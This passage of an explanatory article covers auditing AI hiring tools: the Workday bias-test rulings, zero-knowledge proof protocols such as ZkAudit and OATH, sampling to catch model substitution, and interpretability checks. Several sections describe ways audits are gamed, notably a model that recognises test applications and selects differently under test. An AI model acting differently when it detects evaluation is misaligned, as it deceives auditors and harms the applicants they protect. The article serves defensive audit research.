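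Beeler also refused to order the release of Workday's bias tests. She accepted that attorney-client privilege covered them, because the company's lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived the privilege by mentioning the tests in a fact sheet, but she ruled that mentioning them outside the lawsuit was not enough. Workday can therefore tell the press that it "rigorously" tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups, while applicants can't compare those tests with real decisions. That comparison would expose a system that behaves differently when someone is testing it.

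The ruling relied partly on Workday's statement that it had not submitted the data to a regulator, so an audit commissioned for publication would probably be harder to keep private. According to a legal commentary described by PYMNTS, Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits. That is hard to reconcile with the other accounts unless it refers to different records.

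Workday did have to produce its records from the federal contractor programme and reports on its own workforce. Beeler considered both relevant to whether the company knew of possible disparities, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. But a workforce report leaves out rejected applicants, so it can't supply a selection rate.

Regulators could avoid much of this by requiring employers to keep records of each applicant's score, outcome and group that an auditor can link. An independent body could hold the group labels so that neither the vendor nor the recruiters could use them to adjust results. Employers already have some incentive to keep good records because, according to CDF Labor Law, a plaintiff or enforcement agency may infer a disparity from missing data.

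### Proving which model gave the answers

Cryptography offers a way to check a provider without seeing its trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use such proofs in a protocol called ZkAudit:

1. The provider publishes commitments to its training data and to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because it reveals nothing but prevents the provider from changing the contents later.
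2. The provider proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights.
3. An auditor specifies a calculation, such as the parity gap on a set of applications.
4. The provider runs the calculation privately and publishes the result, with a proof that it used the committed weights.

A provider could not flip ten women's results in such an audit, because it could not produce a valid proof for the altered calculation. It also could not secretly use a fairer model for the audit, as long as someone checks that the public gets answers from the model the provider committed to.

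For small models, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated costs as low as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. The provider does nearly all the work. Proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The protocol reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against manipulated training data.

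A proof that covers only the audit doesn't show how the model behaves afterwards. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) extends the checks to live use with help from the clients who query the model. In hiring, a client might be an employer that sends applications to a vendor's tool. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the protocol. The provider first certifies its model to the auditor. During ordinary use, the auditor receives commitments to the clients' queries and the model's answers, and can later verify that the answers came from the certified model and were fair across groups.

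The auditor doesn't need to verify every answer, and the number it has to check levels off as traffic grows. Suppose the provider certifies a fair model but uses another one for 500 of its 20,000 applicants, or 2.5%. If the auditor checks n answers at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is:

1 − (1 − 0.025)^n

With 119 checks, that chance is 95%. It would be the same with 20 million applicants, provided the substituted share was still 2.5%.

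Checking live answers also protects against a favourable choice of test data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* points out that a provider that picks the data for the initial certification can forge it to get a good result, but OATH can then use the clients' real queries instead. But no proof can show that someone entered an applicant's race or sex truthfully, or that recruiters acted on the model's answer.

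The main obstacle to using these proofs on language models is the amount of computation they require. In the tests reported in *FairZK* (2025), which all used small models, OATH took about a second on census data and half a second on COMPAS, and *FairZK*'s own method was about 100 times faster or more. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) describes such proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

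An alternative to cryptographic proofs is to run the model inside secure hardware, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it ran. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for audits on demand, sampling for large streams of decisions, and secure hardware where people are willing to trust it. Sampling would suit a busy hiring tool, but if the tool runs on a large language model, even proofs for a sample may take too much computation, which leaves secure hardware. Secure hardware requires trust in its manufacturer, as Godinot and colleagues note, and cryptographic proofs require the provider's cooperation, so a regulator would probably have to mandate either one.

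### Why a fixed model can still recognise a test

Verifying the model stops a provider from swapping it, but a single unchanged model can still treat artificial and real applications differently. Suppose a model selects 40% of women whose résumés contain the placeholders typical of artificial applications, and 35% of other women. An auditor who sends artificial résumés measures 40%. Every proof that the verified model made the decisions is still valid, because the same weights produced both selection rates.

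A provider could also run the certified weights with one prompt for the auditor and another for employers. Karvonen and Marks found that a description of the employer was enough to change the racial gap. The commitment therefore has to cover the whole system, including the prompt, any text the software adds and the cut-off for selection. Even then, the model could react to the résumé itself.

A certificate based on live decisions would catch this model, because the auditor would measure the 35%. The cryptography only makes the count of those decisions trustworthy, so an auditor with complete, accurate records could calculate the same ratio without it.

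### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to the weights could try to check whether recognising a test changes the model's decisions. The most direct method is to run the same applications twice, once normally and once while suppressing the model's internal signal that it is being tested. If the model selects 80 of 200 women normally but 70 with the signal suppressed, and the number of men selected doesn't change, recognising the test probably raised the number of women selected.

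That experiment needs two controls. First, suppressing other internal signals by the same amount should not have the same effect. If it does, the drop may come from general damage to the model. Second, suppressing the test signal on real applications should change little, because those applications are not tests.

A null result would be less informative, because the auditor may have suppressed a signal for benchmark formatting while the model recognised the test in another way. For example, steering with Nguyen and colleagues' probes barely changed behaviour that a statement in the prompt largely reversed. Interventions can also have side effects. Karvonen and Marks's edit raised one model's overall acceptance rate.

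Internal inspection also can't find cheating that happens outside the model, such as code that changes the model's answers to auditors. A provider could also give the auditor a different model from the one in use. The cryptographic methods would help with this second problem, since a commitment could tie the inspected weights to the ones in use.

Some researchers now study model internals with practical uses like this in mind. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a research team's move towards testable tasks that address safety problems in today's models. The speaker says Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one influence on the move.

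Anthropic's research was about safety tests, not hiring, and methods for detecting subtle differences between job applicants may be less developed. Outside auditors also usually have less expertise and less access to a model than the company that built it.

Even an unreliable monitor of internal activity could help an auditor choose which models to investigate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hiring models rate test cases differently from real ones, and a monitor flags 80% of those models but also 10% of the others. It would flag 135 models, of which only 40 have the problem, so a flag would be a poor basis for a fine. But if the auditor could collect real decisions from only 135 models, checking the flagged ones would find 40 of the 50, compared with about seven if the auditor chose at random.

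### How the designs compare

The two designs in the table that measure live decisions come closest to handling all three kinds of adaptation, but they need records or computing power that auditors often lack.

| Audit design | Provider falsifies its answers | Provider tunes the system or picks a lucky version | Model recognises the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced black-box audit | Very weak: ten changes in 400 can be enough | Fresh cases and a strict confidence interval help | Weak if the cases look artificial |
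| Secret right answers | Useful on easy tasks, weak on hiring | Fresh cases help | Misses a model that becomes fairer and more accurate under test |
| Second source of decisions | Good if the provider can't manipulate the source | Helps if the source is large enough to measure the ratio itself | Works only with real or indistinguishable applications |
| Hidden queries | Modest improvement over an announced audit | Little help | Little help if the whole pool looks artificial |
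| Count of all real decisions | Good if applicants can confirm the records | Good with large numbers, slow for small employers | Good, because there is no test to recognise |
| Proof of which model answered | Strong if it covers the whole system | Little help: a lucky version can get a valid proof | No help |
| Certificate on live decisions | Strong if the group labels are true | Good with large numbers | Good, but too costly for large language models without secure hardware |
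| Inspection of internals | Misses changes made outside the model | Little help | Useful for choosing what to investigate, too unreliable for a verdict |
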